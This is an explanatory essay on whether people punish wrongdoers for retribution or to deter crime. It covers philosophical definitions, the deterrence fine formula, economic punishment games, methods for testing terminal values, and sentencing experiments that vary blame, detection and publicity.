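# Evidence on whether people punish for its own sake or to deter

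## What it means to punish for retribution or for deterrence

Punishment is a burden that someone deliberately imposes on a wrongdoer because of the wrong. When a state punishes, through fines, prison terms or compulsory work, the sentence also expresses condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) uses that condemnation to distinguish a punishment from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket. People usually defend punishment by saying either that offenders deserve it or that it prevents crime. Both reasons mostly support punishing the same people, so it is hard to tell from ordinary life which one motivates a person who punishes. Psychologists and economists have therefore looked for cases where the two reasons support different decisions.

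Suppose a bookkeeper has stolen $10,000 from her employer, and two judges must each propose a sentence. The first is a retributivist who wants to give her what she deserves, and so needs to know how much she took, whether she meant to take it, who suffered and why she did it. The second cares only about preventing future thefts, and so needs to know how often employers discover such thefts, how much a dishonest bookkeeper stands to gain, whether other bookkeepers will hear of the sentence, and whether this one would steal again.

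If employers discover only one such theft in ten, the retributivist keeps the sentence the same, because being hard to discover doesn't make the theft any worse. His colleague, who punishes to deter, raises it, perhaps steeply, because a thief who expects to escape nine times in ten will not be deterred by a penalty that would have stopped her if discovery were certain.

If the bookkeeper had instead needed the money for her child's operation, the retributivist would reduce her punishment, but his colleague, who punishes to deter, might well increase it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789) argued in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences* that punishment must rise with the strength of the temptation, because a penalty smaller than the expected profit of the offence prevents nothing. He conceded that yielding to a strong temptation is weaker evidence of a depraved character,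 and he allowed this to justify some leniency, but never enough to make the punishment ineffective.

### The aims of punishment

Retribution, also called just deserts, is punishing an offender because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong. Its classic source is Immanuel Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant wrote that a court may never punish "merely as a means to promote some other good". It must find a person punishable before anyone considers what use the punishment might have. He thought a court should reject with contempt an offer to spare a condemned man who agreed to dangerous medical experiments, even if doctors would learn from them. Kant set the amount of punishment by the law of retribution, like for like, but did not apply it literally. For example, he thought a rich man who insults someone of lower rank should have to apologise and kiss his victim's hand, since a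 fine would hardly trouble him.

Kant's best-known example removes the usual benefits of punishing. He imagines the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and holds that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. Duindam, in *How can punishment be justified?*, reprints the passage and warns against reading it as a defence of revenge, since Kant also held that nobody may punish out of hatred. This distinction matters for psychology too, because judging that someone deserves to suffer and angrily wanting to hurt him are different states of mind, and a punishment by itself does not show which of them produced it.

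Philosophers also distinguish positive retributivism, which holds that desert is itself a reason to punish, from negative retributivism, which holds only that people should not be punished unless they deserve it, or more than they deserve. Someone who accepts only the negative view may have no wish to punish for its own sake.

Deterrence is punishment meant to discourage future offences through fear of the penalty. Special deterrence is aimed at the offender, while general deterrence is aimed at other potential offenders. Bentham, the classic advocate of deterrence, thought general prevention was the chief end of punishment. He held that punishing an offence that could never recur would only add one evil to another, which is the opposite of Kant's view of the island. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* distinguishes deterrence from reform, which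 tries to change the offender's moral motives. Deterrence leaves those motives alone and gives her a selfish reason to obey.

Incapacitation prevents further offences by making the offender unable to commit them, as imprisonment does. The case for it depends on how dangerous the offender is, so Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, varied the likelihood of further crimes in their experiments. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, note that the right length of an incapacitating sentence does not depend on how hard the offender was to catch, and that the same reasoning could justify incapacitating dangerous people who have not yet done anything.

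Some philosophers add a further aim of punishment: to communicate censure to the offender or to the public. This aim is hard to classify because many retributivists regard the censure as something the offender deserves, but a person might equally want to send the message for its effects.

### Justification, motive and function

The question "Why do people punish?" can be about what justifies punishment, what punishers are trying to achieve, or how people came to have such aims. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. For example, a parliament may justify its prisons by their deterrent effect while voters want only to see criminals suffer. A consequentialist, who judges practices by their results, can even make the voters' retributive motive part of a non-retributive justification, by arguing that satisfying it helps prevent vigilantism and private revenge.

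The evidence from experiments and surveys bears on whether punishing wrongdoers is a terminal value for many people, meaning something they want for its own sake and not only for its effects.

Biologists distinguish between a behaviour's proximate motive, which is what the individual is trying to do, and its ultimate function, which is the reason evolution produced individuals who try to do it. People usually eat because they are hungry and food tastes good, rather than in order to reproduce, but hunger exists because eating helps people reproduce. Retributive anger may work in the same way. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, both critics of retributivism, have drawn on the idea that retributive emotions evolved because they stabilise cooperation. If that is right, the emotions exist partly because punishment changes behaviour, but the people who feel them need not be trying to change anyone's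 behaviour. Learning could also separate motive from function within one lifetime, if a child picks up a habit of punishing because it usually works and later punishes without considering whether it will work.

Greene and Singer use the evolutionary explanation of punishment to argue against the belief that wrongdoers really deserve to suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their opponents reply that the same argument would discredit the intuitions behind consequentialism. This dispute is about whether retribution is justified. It doesn't settle whether people punish for retribution or for deterrence, and neither would proof that punishment is useful to the groups that practise it.

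### The deterrent penalty

The deterrent penalty has a standard formula. Let *h* be the harm that an offence does, *p* the probability that the offender has to pay for it, and *F* the fine. On average the offender can expect to lose *pF*. Assume that she is risk-neutral, meaning that a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 is exactly as bad in her eyes as the certain loss of $10,000. She will then offend only if she gains more than *pF*. Economists who work on law enforcement usually want her to offend only if her gain exceeds the harm to others, and she will behave in this way if

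*pF* = *h*, so that *F* = *h*/*p*.

When detection is certain, the fine equals the harm, which is the first result Polinsky and Shavell (2005) derive in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. For the bookkeeper's $10,000, the fine is then $10,000. If the probability of detection, *p*, is 0.5, the fine is $20,000, and if *p* is 0.1, it is $100,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 in each case.

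| Harm | Fine if detection is certain | Fine at *p* = 0.5 | Fine at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

A retributivist would also punish the $20,000 theft more severely than the $10,000 theft, but would see no reason for the fine to grow from left to right.

Judges use both ideas, sometimes in the same opinion. In 2003 an American appeals court upheld an award to two hotel guests bitten by bedbugs. The managers had known about the infestation for years, refused an offer to spray every room for $500, and kept renting out rooms they had marked as unfit. The jury gave each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Posner (2003), in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc*, started from the principle that punishment should be proportional to the wrongfulness of the act, then added that a wrongdoer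 who escapes half the time should pay double when caught.

If the $5,000 is the whole harm, the formula gives the jury's total of $191,000 when about one victim in 38 makes the hotel pay. Posner did not estimate this fraction. He called the exact amount of the award arbitrary and suspected that the jurors had awarded $1,000 for each of the hotel's 191 rooms. Nobody could tell from the sum whether the jurors were angry at the managers or were making up for the guests who never sued.

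The same difficulty affects any experiment that shows people punishing worse crimes more. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002), which reports the most influential set of sentencing experiments, describes deterrence theory as "relatively unconcerned with the magnitude of the harm". That is too strong, because doubling the harm doubles the deterrent fine when *p* is fixed.

Bentham's version of deterrence also calls for harsher punishment of worse crimes. He wanted the punishment to outweigh the offender's profit rather than match the harm, but he added that greater harm justifies heavier punishment. He also wanted penalties graded so that a person set on committing a crime would choose the less serious one. If kidnapping carried the same sentence as kidnapping followed by murder, the kidnapper would have no legal reason to spare the victim. Both theories therefore predict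 that people will punish more serious crimes more severely, so this pattern does not by itself show that anyone is punishing for retribution.

Better tests use facts that matter to prevention but not to desert. One is the probability of detection, and another is publicity, since a sentence that nobody hears of cannot deter the public. Carlsmith and colleagues infer that someone who punishes to deter should be harsher when the press will report the case widely. This prediction is less certain than the one for detection, because a judge might think that a lighter sentence would deter enough people if it were well reported. The most direct fact is the punishment's effect on future conduct. Someone who wants only to deter has no reason to punish if she believes that it will change nobody's behaviour, and has a reason to refrain if she believes that it will make behaviour worse.

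Even the test with *p* needs careful interpretation, because a thoughtful participant could reject the formula's assumptions. The formula treats *p* as fixed, which suits a juror judging one offender, but a government can choose *p*. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a government could save on policing by setting fines as high as possible and catching fewer people. In the simplest version of that scheme, the fine does not depend on the harm at all. For prison terms, Polinsky and Shavell find no simple formula even when *p* is fixed, because prison is costly and the later years of a sentence may matter less to an offender than the early ones.

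According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criminological research suggests that the certainty of capture deters more than the severity of the sentence. A well-informed participant might therefore doubt that extra years in prison can make up for a low chance of capture. Another might want only to reduce crime and still refuse to impose a $100,000 fine for a $10,000 theft, because she thinks no one should be punished more than they deserve. Indifference to *p* alone is thus moderate evidence against a deterrent motive, and indifference to *p*, publicity and future conduct together would be much stronger evidence.

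### Punishment in economic games

Recommending a sentence for an imaginary thief costs the participant nothing. Economists have therefore studied costly punishment, in which people spend their own money to reduce someone else's.

In second-party punishment, the victim does the punishing. The simplest case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. In the public goods game, members of a group decide how much to put into a common pot. In a typical four-player version, each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player does best by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others put in. The players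 then see who contributed what, and each may pay, say, one token to take three from another.

Third-party punishment is punishment by someone the offence did not harm, who therefore has no injury of their own to avenge. In the usual experiment, one player decides how to split money with a second player, who has no say, and an observer can spend her own money to fine the first player.

In a one-shot anonymous game, strangers interact once, for real money, and cannot identify each other. The punisher therefore cannot gain better treatment from the same person later, or a reputation for toughness or fairness. If the offender goes on to play with somebody else, though, she may still be punishing to protect that stranger. The design rules out this motive only if the offender has no further rounds to play or never learns of the punishment.

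## How to test whether a desire is for its own sake

If researchers rule out one motive for punishing, people may still be punishing as a means to some other end. To test whether people punish for its own sake, researchers need to define precisely what that would mean and how it would show in behaviour.

### Terminal values, instrumental desires and heuristics

Philosophers usually call a terminal value an intrinsic desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a person desires something intrinsically if she wants it at least partly for itself. The entry's example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, but also because he would sleep badly otherwise. Similarly, someone may want thieves punished both because they deserve it and because punishment deters. Evidence that she cares about deterrence is therefore not evidence that she lacks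 a terminal value for retribution. The test is whether she would still want thieves punished at all if she thought that punishment prevented nothing.

A purely instrumental desire would disappear. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, imagines wanting to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. He makes the distinction exact with a simple model from decision theory. A decision-maker assigns each possible outcome *O* a number, its utility *U*(*O*), and has beliefs about how probable each outcome is after each action *A*. The expected utility of an action is

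*EU*(*A*) = Σ *U*(*O*) × *P*(*O* | *A*).

Suppose a man assigns a utility of 1 to his sister's survival and 0 to her death. If he believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, those are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug, so he gives it to her. If he comes to believe that penicillin would lower her chance to 0.1, he withholds it. His terminal values, represented by his utility function *U*, are the same in both cases. The instrumental value of penicillin changes because it depends on how likely he thinks the drug is to save her.

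The model fits punishment too. Suppose that a woman is deciding whether to punish a thief. Let *d* be the value she places on the thief's getting what he deserves, *v* the value of preventing one theft, *n* the number of thefts she expects the punishment to prevent, and *k* what punishing costs her. She will punish if

*d* + *nv* > *k*.

If she cares only about deterrence, *d* is zero, and she has no reason to pay for a punishment that prevents no thefts. If she values retribution for its own sake, *d* is above zero, and she will still punish when *n* is zero, as long as *d* exceeds the cost.

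People rarely make such calculations. Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as a shortcut that saves a planner from tracing every consequence. Someone driving to a shop for chocolate wants to get into his car, but he would not tear the door off with a steam shovel, because he notices when the shortcut stops serving the plan. An instrumental heuristic is a shortcut that a person applies without noticing. A woman who has learned that punishing wrongdoers usually prevents wrongdoing may want a thief punished even where it can prevent nothing. Her *d* is zero, but she punishes when *n* is zero because she never considered *n*. Baron and Sunstein's overgeneralization theory explains much punishment this way.

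The encyclopedia's entry also distinguishes a means to an end from an instance of it. If I hold my tongue with a noisy drunk because I want to be tolerant, holding my tongue is an example of tolerance, not a cause of it. A retributivist's wish to jail a thief has the same structure. He may say he wants the thief jailed so that the thief gets what he deserves. That makes the prison term sound like a means to an end, but in his view the prison term is itself what the thief deserves.

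### How a means can become an end

People can start out wanting something as a means and come to want it for its own sake. The classic example is money, which Mill discussed in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", except for what it buys, and that some people come to want it for itself because they associate it with those things. His evidence is that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing while the desires it could satisfy are fading.

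The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has a modern theory, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of how people come to want something for its own sake because it has led to other things they want. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence often comes just before it gets them, and through reward-based learning the baby comes to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it understands the connection. If punishing often stops other people's bad behaviour, people could come to want to punish in the same way. Punishing would then be a terminal value, even though it became one through its effects.

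Mill held that the miser wants money as a part of his happiness. G. E. Moore objected, in *Hedonism* (1903), that Mill could not admit that people desire money in itself and still argue that they desire only pleasure. A similar dispute arises about punishment, since a person might want a thief to suffer, or might want the satisfaction of knowing that he suffers.

### Removing the supposed end

The most common test removes the end that a behaviour is supposed to serve and checks whether the behaviour persists. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in a psychology magazine, compares a behaviour with two possible goals to one equation with two unknowns. If someone shows interest in order to get a better grade, the interest should vanish once the grades are given. If it persists, the grade was not the ultimate goal.

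The social psychologist Daniel Batson applied this method to helping. He wanted to know whether people who feel empathy for someone in need want to help for its own sake or to benefit themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how he and his colleagues tested the selfish explanations one at a time.

One such explanation is that people help because others will think badly of them if they refuse. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes by "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student. The experimenters told some of them to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus objectively on her writing technique, then unexpectedly invited them all to spend time with her. Half of the students could refuse in secret, because they answered in sealed envelopes and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. The rest knew that Janet and the experimenter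 would both find out if they refused. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others whether or not a refusal would be secret, so fear of disapproval does not explain why empathy made them more helpful.

Another selfish explanation is that people help to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. In a 1981 experiment, students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of a woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. She said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them, and the experimenter asked each student to take her place. Some of the students could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. To encourage empathy, the experimenters gave some students a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look like their own. Students with little empathy helped less when they could easily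 leave, as expected if they wanted to end their own discomfort. Those with more empathy tended to help even when leaving was easy.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in their 1998 book *Unto Others* that selfish motives could still explain Batson's results, although they rejected egoism themselves on evolutionary grounds. Batson replied in a 2000 review of the same title that experiments had already ruled out every explanation they offered. One selfish explanation is that a student may expect to keep thinking about Elaine after he leaves, so leaving won't end his distress but helping might. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the sufferer out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with more helping when people expected to forget easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some participants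 may have believed God would punish them for refusing, a possibility that can't be excluded by keeping their answers secret from other people.

Experiments on punishment have the same weakness. A participant who reads that nobody will hear of a punishment may still assume that others will find out, so deterrence remains a possible motive for her. Even an experiment that fully removed deterrence would rule out only one possible goal. Batson concluded in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against the claim that upholding justice is an ultimate goal for anyone. His experiments tested selfish reasons for helping, and even if they had excluded all of them, they would have done little to separate compassion from a wish to follow a moral principle.

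### Price, satisfaction and correction

A second test is whether people will pay to punish, as in the economic games. Someone who gives up her own money to punish wants to do so enough to forgo other things she wants. But she may want it only as a means to something else, just as people buy penicillin to get well. In the formula above, *d* + *nv* can exceed *k* because of either term. Payment is therefore good evidence about whether people want to punish for its own sake mainly when the experimenter has also removed the useful effects of punishing.

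People can want something for its own sake and still refuse to make a sacrifice for it, because the desire may be weak or another desire may be stronger. When Batson's group repeated the Elaine experiment with a warning that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt empathy behaved as the selfish explanation predicts. They may have had the same ultimate desire to help and a stronger desire to avoid pain. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his sister. He would let her die if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but it does not follow that he values her life only as a means.

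Researchers can also look at what would satisfy a desire. Suppose the bookkeeper who stole $10,000 later loses $10,000 to a burglar. The burglary gives me what I wanted if I only wanted her to be no richer than honest people, but not if I wanted her to understand that people condemn what she did. If I wanted her punished because she deserved it, I may feel that some justice has been done, but nobody has punished her.

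False news can help distinguish wanting someone to suffer from wanting relief from one's own anger. Suppose I hear, wrongly, that the bookkeeper has gone to prison. If I wanted only relief, I have it, but if I wanted her to suffer, I mistakenly believe I got what I wanted. Yudkowsky uses the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck to show that people can aim at something beyond their own state of mind. She is trying to keep him alive, and she won't be there to enjoy it. Likewise, a punisher may enjoy seeing a thief punished without punishing for the sake of that enjoyment. General deterrence needs only the false news, because a prison term that everyone believes in frightens other bookkeepers as much as a real one would.

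The remaining test is to show a person that an act won't achieve its end and see whether she still wants to do it. In Yudkowsky's example, a man about to drive to a shop for chocolate puts his car keys away when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. This correction test differs from only removing the end, which may leave the participant to notice the change for herself. In a correction test, the experimenter points out the conflict between what she is doing and what she says it is for, and gives her a chance to change her mind.

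People can be wrong about what they want for its own sake. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, observes that it is easy to mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one if the two nearly always occur together. He suggests separating them with thought experiments, such as asking whether it would matter if a rare species of rodent with no effect on anything else disappeared. The equivalent for punishment is a case like Kant's island murderer, in which an offender deserves to suffer but his suffering would do nobody any good.

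### Habits that outlast their purpose

Research on animal learning shows why the correction test is needed. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then feeds it the same pellets away from the lever and makes it sick afterward, repeating this until the rat refuses to eat them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the results of pressing. If it had been pressing to get pellets, it should now press less.

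The length of training can affect whether rats keep pressing a lever for food that now repels them. In experiments that the psychologist Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets repelled them, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food.

The usual explanation is that after long training, the sight of the lever makes the rat press it out of habit, without any thought of food. Someone who saw only that the rat kept pressing after its reward had lost all value might conclude that it wanted to press levers for its own sake. Testing whether the rat would sacrifice something to press the lever would not correct this mistake, because pressing already takes effort.

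Mill saw that people do this too. In the chapter where he discusses the miser, he wrote that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". People can therefore keep doing something after its original purpose is gone either because they now desire it for its own sake or because it has become a habit, and the two look alike from outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) make a similar proposal about helping. They argue that a habitual system repeats actions that have brought a person rewards, while a "Pavlovian" system produces responses that succeeded in the evolutionary past. Either system can make someone help when there is nothing to gain, even without an ultimate desire to help.

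The comparison with rats is imperfect. The rat no longer wants the food, whereas participants in punishment experiments usually still want less crime but are given a case where punishment cannot reduce it. Proposing a sentence also takes more thought than pressing a lever, and several attempts to give people lever-pressing habits by overtraining them have failed. A heuristic about punishment would be a rule of judgment rather than a reflex. But in both cases, the behavior alone doesn't reveal the motive. People who punish where punishment cannot deter may want retribution for itself or may be following a rule that usually works. Only the correction test directly helps distinguish these explanations, because someone following such a rule should stop punishing once she sees that the rule is failing, whereas someone who wants retribution for itself has no reason to stop.

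### Why correction can mislead

Suppose an experimenter tells a man that a certain punishment will deter nobody, and he still wants to impose it. He may not believe the experimenter. Most people have seen punishment work on children, drivers and dogs, and one paragraph in a questionnaire is weak evidence against that. He may also believe the experimenter but think it dangerous to make exceptions to punishing, because people who judge each case separately make mistakes or excuse their friends. He would then support the rule for its effects, even though applying it here has none. Or he may agree that the punishment is pointless and still want it despite wishing he didn't, as a smoker may crave cigarettes. Mill noted that habits can operate against a person's deliberate preference.

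The test can also miss a desire to punish for its own sake. If the man gives up the punishment, he may still have had that desire but been ashamed to defend it once the respectable reason was gone. As the In-Mind article warns, people often do not know their ultimate goals, or will not admit to them.

Arguing with people about a desire may change it rather than reveal what it was. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that people who come to believe they would want something if they were rational tend to start wanting it for itself. An experimenter who persuades people that pointless punishment is irrational might therefore remove a terminal value they had before the experiment. Yudkowsky calls the search for one's own terminal values "error-prone", and people don't always have a settled preference to find. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia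 of Philosophy, people chose one of two bets but were often willing to pay more for the other. Answers about punishment may depend just as much on how the experimenter asks.

These problems make some results of the correction test more informative than others. If people accept that a punishment will prevent nothing, correctly explain why, and still say without embarrassment that the offender should suffer it, it is hard to believe that they are relying on a heuristic about deterrence. People who don't change their minds after a single sentence of instruction provide much weaker evidence against that explanation.

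### What five explanations of punishment predict

The table applies the four tests to five explanations of why people punish. "Other final aims" covers anything besides retribution that people might want for its own sake, such as equality, status or sending a message.

| Explanation | If punishment cannot deter | If punishing costs money | What satisfies the punisher | Once she sees that it cannot deter |
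|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert as a terminal value | Still punishes | Pays up to a limit, even in secret | The offender suffers what he deserves for the wrong | Still wants to punish |
| Calculated deterrence | Stops | Pays only if the crimes prevented are worth more | Fewer offences | Stops |
| Instrumental heuristic | Still punishes, without checking | Pays, though a high price may make her check | Following the rule; on reflection, fewer offences | Stops |
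| Pursuit of reputation | Still punishes if others will know | Pays if others will know | Other people's good opinion | Still punishes if others approve |
| Other final aims | Still punishes if it serves the aim | Pays up to a limit, even in secret | Equality: a smaller gap. Status: a higher rank than the offender. Message: the offender understands | Still punishes if it serves the aim |

One person may fit several rows. A victim might want the thief to suffer, hope to frighten off other thieves and enjoy looking tough. If her punishing the thief could no longer deter anyone, she would then punish less but not stop. The drop in punishment is evidence that deterrence was one of her reasons, and the punishment that remains needs another explanation.

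The row for heuristics is based on the assumption that people learned to punish because punishment deters. They might instead have learned to punish because it wins approval, and would then keep doing it even when nobody is watching. Telling such a person that her punishment will not reduce crime would not change whether she punishes. To test whether she wants to punish for its own sake, an experimenter would have to point out that nobody will ever know what she did.

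## Sentencing experiments that vary desert and deterrence separately

Desert and deterrence depend on different facts about a crime, so researchers can change those facts one at a time and see which changes affect the sentence. In this method, which psychologists call policy-capturing, researchers write several versions of a crime story and ask people to sentence the offender. If sentences rise with the wickedness of the act but stay the same however hard the offender was to catch, the researchers infer that people were punishing for desert.

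These experiments don't rely on people to explain why they punish. Carlsmith and colleagues note that people tend to agree with every justification for punishment on a questionnaire, because all of them sound respectable, and that people often don't know what drove their decisions. The kind of punishment also reveals less about people's motives than it once did. A community that exiled a man evidently wanted to be rid of him, but a prison term can deter, incapacitate or give the offender what he deserves.

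The inference is valid only if participants can tell which facts are relevant to which aim. To check this, the researchers gave 117 Princeton students short descriptions of just deserts and deterrence, then asked them to sort nine pieces of information by the theory they belonged to. Five, such as the offender's age, were meant to belong to neither. The students sorted the other four as follows.

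| Information | Just deserts | Deterrence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | 76% | 16% | 9% |
| Extenuating circumstances | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 68% | 23% |
| Publicity | 11% | 76% | 14% |

Most students agreed with the philosophers, but about a third did not connect the chance of detection with deterrence, even though they had just read what deterrence was. A reviewer suggested finding out what ordinary people think deters crime and building the stories from that. The researchers kept to the philosophers' theories, which were already well developed. That choice is better suited to testing whether people reason as Bentham did than whether they want to prevent crime, since someone may want to prevent crime but have a different idea of how to do it.

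### The embezzler and the dry cleaner

In Study 1, 336 Princeton students each read one story. Some read about James, a store clerk who steals $5,600 from his employers over eight months to pay for bars and football bets. Others read about Ralph, who owns a chain of dry-cleaning plants and lives well. To protect his profits, he dumps about every third load of used chemicals in fields outside town. He knows the chemicals are likely to seep into wells, and contact with them doubles a person's risk of two rare cancers.

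James's and Ralph's offences differ in seriousness. In a third story, the offence stays the same but the motive changes. John, an executive in an international corporation, skims small sums from its currency conversions. In one version, he gives the money to workers in the corporation's overseas factories, many of whom earn less than they need to live on. In the other, he owes it to loan sharks after losing bets on football.

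The researchers combined these differences with facts relevant to deterrence. Some students read that the store's accounts made a theft like James's very easy to detect. Others read that the accounts made it almost impossible to detect and that only a series of coincidences had exposed him. In a separate set of stories, the researchers varied publicity instead. Either a major newspaper would run a detailed feature on the case, or the sentence would get almost no coverage.

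The students rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 1 to 7 and chose a sentence from a 13-point scale, from not guilty to life in prison. These were the average severity ratings.

| | Less blameworthy offender | More blameworthy offender |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect, or little publicity | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Hard to detect, or wide publicity | 4.17 | 5.46 |

Greater blame raised the average sentence rating by about 1.3 points, from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. The deterrence facts raised it by about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Given the spread of the ratings, the true effect could be as large as a third of a point, but not much larger. Even a third of a point is much less than we would expect from people who want to deter. Under the standard deterrence formula, the fine would be nine times as high at a store where an audit would catch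 one thief in ten as at a store where it would catch nine in ten.

Perhaps the students had overlooked the deterrence facts. The researchers did not check this in Study 1, because they thought it would seem nonsensical to say that a crime was very hard to detect and then ask how hard it was to detect. However, students who favoured deterrence as a general principle responded slightly more to the deterrence facts than students who favoured desert, which indirectly suggests that some had noticed them. This difference was borderline statistically significant and accounted for about 2% of the variation in severity, compared with 26% for blame.

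In Study 2, 329 students read stories with stronger contrasts. The offender either dumped toxic waste for profit or embezzled money for underpaid workers, and his crime was either hard to detect and likely to be in the news or easy to detect and unlikely to be in the news. This time the students also rated detection and publicity on 7-point scales. They put the difficulty of detection at 5.6 for the hard-to-detect crimes and 2.8 for the others, and the likely publicity at 5.4 and 2.3. They had clearly noticed these facts, but their sentences did not depend on them. Greater blame raised the average severity from 2.9 to 5.0, or from three or four weeks in jail to a year.

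Study 1 varied detection and publicity in separate stories and found no sign that either mattered. This makes it less likely that combining them hid a deterrent motive, which could have happened if students thought that a well-reported sentence could be lighter, so that the two effects cancelled out.

### Moral outrage

In both studies, students also reported how morally outraged they were. In Study 1, students who read about the more blameworthy offender saw the crime as more serious, felt more outrage and punished more. Once the researchers statistically controlled for outrage and perceived seriousness, blameworthiness no longer predicted punishment. Its standardised coefficient, which measures the strength of the link, fell from 0.48 to −0.01. Psychologists would call this mediation, meaning that blameworthy acts led to harsher sentences through outrage and perceived seriousness.

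Outrage explained less in Study 2. When the researchers controlled for it, the link between perceived seriousness and punishment fell from 0.71 to 0.36, so perceived seriousness also seemed to affect sentences directly. The offender's reasons also seemed to have a direct effect.

Nobody manipulated outrage itself, so it is uncertain whether outrage led to longer sentences or the reverse. A student who has just chosen a long sentence may report strong outrage to match it. In Study 2, however, some students answered the questions about outrage before sentencing and others afterwards, and the results were the same. A harder problem is that outrage is consistent with either motive. Someone outraged by Ralph may want him to suffer for what he did, or may badly want to prevent anyone from doing it again.

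### What sentencers ask to know

Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, let participants choose which facts to see instead of varying the facts. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), participants at first knew only that a crime had taken place. Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, reports that the 42 students then had five chances to request a category of information. Some categories were relevant to retribution, such as the harm done and the offender's intent. Others were relevant to incapacitation, such as the likelihood of another offence, or to deterrence, such as publicity.

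The students tended to ask for retributive information first, and getting it made them more confident in their sentences. In another experiment, Carlsmith chose the information at random, and students who received retributive information again tended to be more confident than the others.

The order of the requests is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who knows only that a crime occurred needs to find out what kind of crime it was. The deterrence formula also starts with the harm, so a student who meant to apply it would ask about harm first too. The later requests are more informative. Darley's *Citizens' Assignments of Punishments for Moral Transgressions* reports that some participants went on to ask for facts relevant to incapacitation, and that these facts slightly changed their sentences.

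Keller, Oswald, Stucki and colleagues (2010), in *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye*, repeated the exercise online with three Western European samples of about 50 to 80 people each. They changed the procedure to make it a more conservative test of the claim that people care mainly about retribution. Retribution still came first in all three studies, but the changes strongly affected the overall pattern of results, which suggests that the size of its lead depends a good deal on the task's design.

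The claim that people's spontaneous punishments follow desert is now known as intuitive retributivism. In 2020 Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig argued for a more flexible view, that people's aims vary with the situation. On this view, people who want to deter others should care whether others can observe the punishment. The publicity stories had tested this and found no effect. In 2022 Twardawski, Gollwitzer and colleagues edited *The Motivational Basis of Punishment*, a collection of conceptual replications, which test intuitive retributivism by different methods.

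### Offenders who may do it again

An offender's reasons for a crime can also be evidence of whether he will reoffend. A gambler in debt to loan sharks may well steal again, so a student who gave that version of John a longer sentence may have wanted to keep him from doing so. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to vary the risk of reoffending separately from blame.

In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, which Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson published two years before the deterrence studies, 54 university students sentenced the offenders in ten cases. The cases differed in moral seriousness and in how likely the offender was to commit similar crimes. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but did not vary with the risk of reoffending.

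A second experiment, with 83 undergraduates, included an offender whose violence was caused by a brain tumour. Such a man may be very dangerous without deserving much punishment, and the students wanted to confine him to prevent further harm. They evidently understood that confinement protects people, yet they seem to have sentenced ordinary criminals according to desert, without considering how dangerous they were.

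In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) object that experiments like these invite retributive answers. They mainly criticize a study in which Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to rank crimes by how much punishment the offender deserved, and described only his conduct and state of mind. They make a similar complaint about the experiments on the risk of reoffending. Carlsmith described participants in earlier research as assigning "fair" sentences, and someone who hears that word may take the question to be about fairness and ignore prevention. This objection applies less to the deterrence studies, which asked participants for an appropriate punishment, though a student could still have read "appropriate" as "deserved".

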